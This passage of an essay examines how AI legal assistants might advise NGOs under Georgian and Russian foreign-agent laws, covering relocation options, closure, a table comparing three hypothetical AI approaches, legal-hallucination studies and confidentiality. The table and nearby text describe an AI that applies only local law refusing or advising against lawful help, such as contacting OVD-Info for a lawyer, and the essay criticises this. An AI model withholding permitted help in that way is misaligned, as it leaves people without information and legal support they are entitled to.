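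The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) treats relocation as a last resort and describes several forms of it. A group can open a second organisation abroad and keep the first, move its staff but not its registration, or ask a foreign partner to hold its grants and pay its people through freelance contracts. For each option, an AI could find out in an afternoon, for several countries, whether a founder must be a citizen, whether the group needs an office or just a postal address, how much about its work it would have to publish online, and whether the new country exchanges information with the old one.

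The partner arrangement also shows why general advice can be dangerous. ECNL includes a version in which staff stay in their home country and receive the money there, which could now be a crime in Georgia unless the government consents.

An AI could plan the steps for a group that is closing. The group would first find other help for its clients, then pay its staff, settle with donors and file for liquidation. It would also have to decide what to do with its files, which may include medical data about the people it helped. Data-protection law may require the group to delete such records when it no longer needs them, but deleting them after an inspector has asked for them could be an offence, so a lawyer should approve the timing.

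### Where following the law and helping the client part

A useful test for telling restructuring from concealment is whether the group could describe the arrangement truthfully to the regulator. A group that turns down a grant to stay below Georgia's 20 per cent threshold could do so, but one that records a grant as a gift from the director's cousin could not. The test does not settle every case, because repressive laws also punish people who hide nothing. The director of a Georgian group that openly accepted an unapproved grant could still go to prison.

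Three kinds of AI would respond differently. The first applies only local law. The second also applies human-rights law. The third states the risks and leaves the choice to the client.

| Request | Local law only | Human-rights law too | Client decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep foreign income at 19 per cent | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Refuse to register in Georgia and explain why by letter | Helps if it thinks the Act does not cover the group | Helps, and adds the Venice Commission's objections | Helps after stating the maximum sentence |
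| Take an unapproved grant through Estonia | Refuses | Criticises the consent rule, but has no binding judgment to rely on | Explains the penalties, but does not move the money |
| Record the grant as a family gift | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Contact OVD-Info in Russia for a lawyer | Advises against it | Objects to the ban, but warns of prosecution | Explains the danger and suggests other lawyers first |

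The last request is the hardest, because OVD-Info now appears to be on Russia's list of extremist organisations. It isn't clear that asking OVD-Info for a lawyer counts as "taking part" in such an organisation, but Memorial's lawyers already advise people to avoid much slighter contact. An AI that applied only Russian law would steer people away from some of the most experienced defenders in the country.

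The third AI resembles a good lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may discuss the legal consequences of any course of action and help a client test a law's validity in good faith, but may not assist in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal. An AI could likewise explain the grants law to a director who intends to break it, but decline to make the illegal transfer. This gives adults the information they need to decide whether to take a risk for a cause. The director's decision also puts bookkeepers, donors and the people the group serves at risk, so the AI should ask whether they know about it.

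### How often AI gets the law wrong

A client can choose freely only if the AI has described the law correctly. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that look up legal texts before answering, using questions in English about the EU's data-protection regulation and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The best system made at least one false or unsupported claim in 20 per cent of its answers about the regulation and 8 per cent of its answers about the civil code. The worst made one in nearly half of its answers. Questions based on a false premise often produced errors, and questions from ordinary citizens generally produced more errors than questions from legal experts.

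When the director of a small NGO asks an AI which exemption frees her from registering, she assumes that one exists. If none does, the model may accept the mistaken premise and build its answer on it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) identifies this as the most worrying danger for people without lawyers.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured something similar with questions about what American courts had held. Demir removed the correct answer from 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still picked a wrong holding for 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Most were small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning. The strongest models might do better, but small NGOs are likely to use cheap ones.

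Newer models can make more citation errors than older ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The best versions from mid-2024 invented or mismatched 1.23 per cent of their case citations, compared with 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Citing an invented case in an appeal would give a hostile court an easy reason to dismiss the appeal.

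AI models probably give less accurate legal help in small jurisdictions. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested models from late 2024 on everyday legal problems and found errors in 45 per cent of answers for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. The models cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and never summarised it entirely correctly. New South Wales has about 8 million people and publishes its laws in English, whereas Georgia has fewer than 4 million people and its own alphabet. Today's models are better, but the gap between large and small jurisdictions may remain.

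A more recent study from the region, *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), tested 11 models on Ukrainian court decisions. The leading models sorted cases by type with over 96 per cent accuracy. When they had to predict the outcome from the facts, as a group deciding whether to appeal would need them to, the best scored only 44 per cent on a measure that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight.

Models also seem to be more accurate about statutes than about court judgments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 14.8 per cent of the models' references to laws were wrong, compared with 66.9 per cent of their references to precedents. An AI is therefore more likely to get a registration deadline right than to describe correctly how courts have interpreted "political activity".

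A group can cheaply reduce these risks by giving the AI the official text of the law and asking the same question several times in separate conversations. Curran and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that recurring answers were much less likely to be wrong. The group can then pay a lawyer to check the points where the answers disagree.

### Access and confidentiality

Russian groups may not be able to use the strongest models openly. As of 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its services in Russia, so people there relied on VPNs or on resellers, who might read users' messages. Domestic chatbots are easy to reach, but GigaChat, for example, belongs to a state-owned bank. An open-weight model on the group's own computer avoids both problems, though it may know less about Russian law, and the group would have to give it the text of each new amendment.

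The authorities can seize a user's device wherever the model runs. In October 2024 Georgian police raided the homes of Sopo Gelava and Eto Buziashvili, who studied Russian influence operations for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Human Rights Watch reports that officers took their computers and other devices in an investigation of alleged fraud, money laundering and tax evasion, and that both women then moved abroad. A chat history on a seized computer could show which donors a group had approached, which employees wanted to leave and whether the director had asked how to avoid the grants law. A prosecutor could present the director's question as evidence of intent even if the AI had answered it with lawful options.

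Lawyers must normally keep what their clients tell them secret, and a chatbot's privacy terms are no substitute for that duty. An AI that helps organisations designated as foreign agents should tell them this at the start. It can then suggest that users leave out names, describe the case as hypothetical and take the most sensitive questions to a lawyer in person.

### Does helping groups comply strengthen the law?

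Some activists would object to an AI helping organisations comply with these laws at all. Georgia's 2024 law failed because most groups refused to register, and an AI that made the forms easy to complete would have removed one reason to refuse. Each group that registers also makes the remaining refusers easier to isolate.

Refusing to register does not always work, because the government can list an organisation itself, as Russia's Justice Ministry began to do. The work of complying is also part of the harm. Melashvili describes Georgia's system as "slow strangulation", in which paperwork exhausts a group's capacity. An AI that answers a demand for 18 months of records in a day instead of a month leaves staff more time for their work.

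The people who bear the consequences should decide whether to register. One Georgian representative whose organisation registered told Human Rights Watch that the choice was "emotionally devastating", and an AI has no standing to tell someone in her position to risk prison for the sake of other groups. But before preparing the form, it could tell her how few Georgian groups have registered, whether officials have fined any that refused, and that many groups are challenging the law together in Strasbourg. If she still wants to register, it should fill in the form carefully and include no more about her staff and beneficiaries than the law requires.
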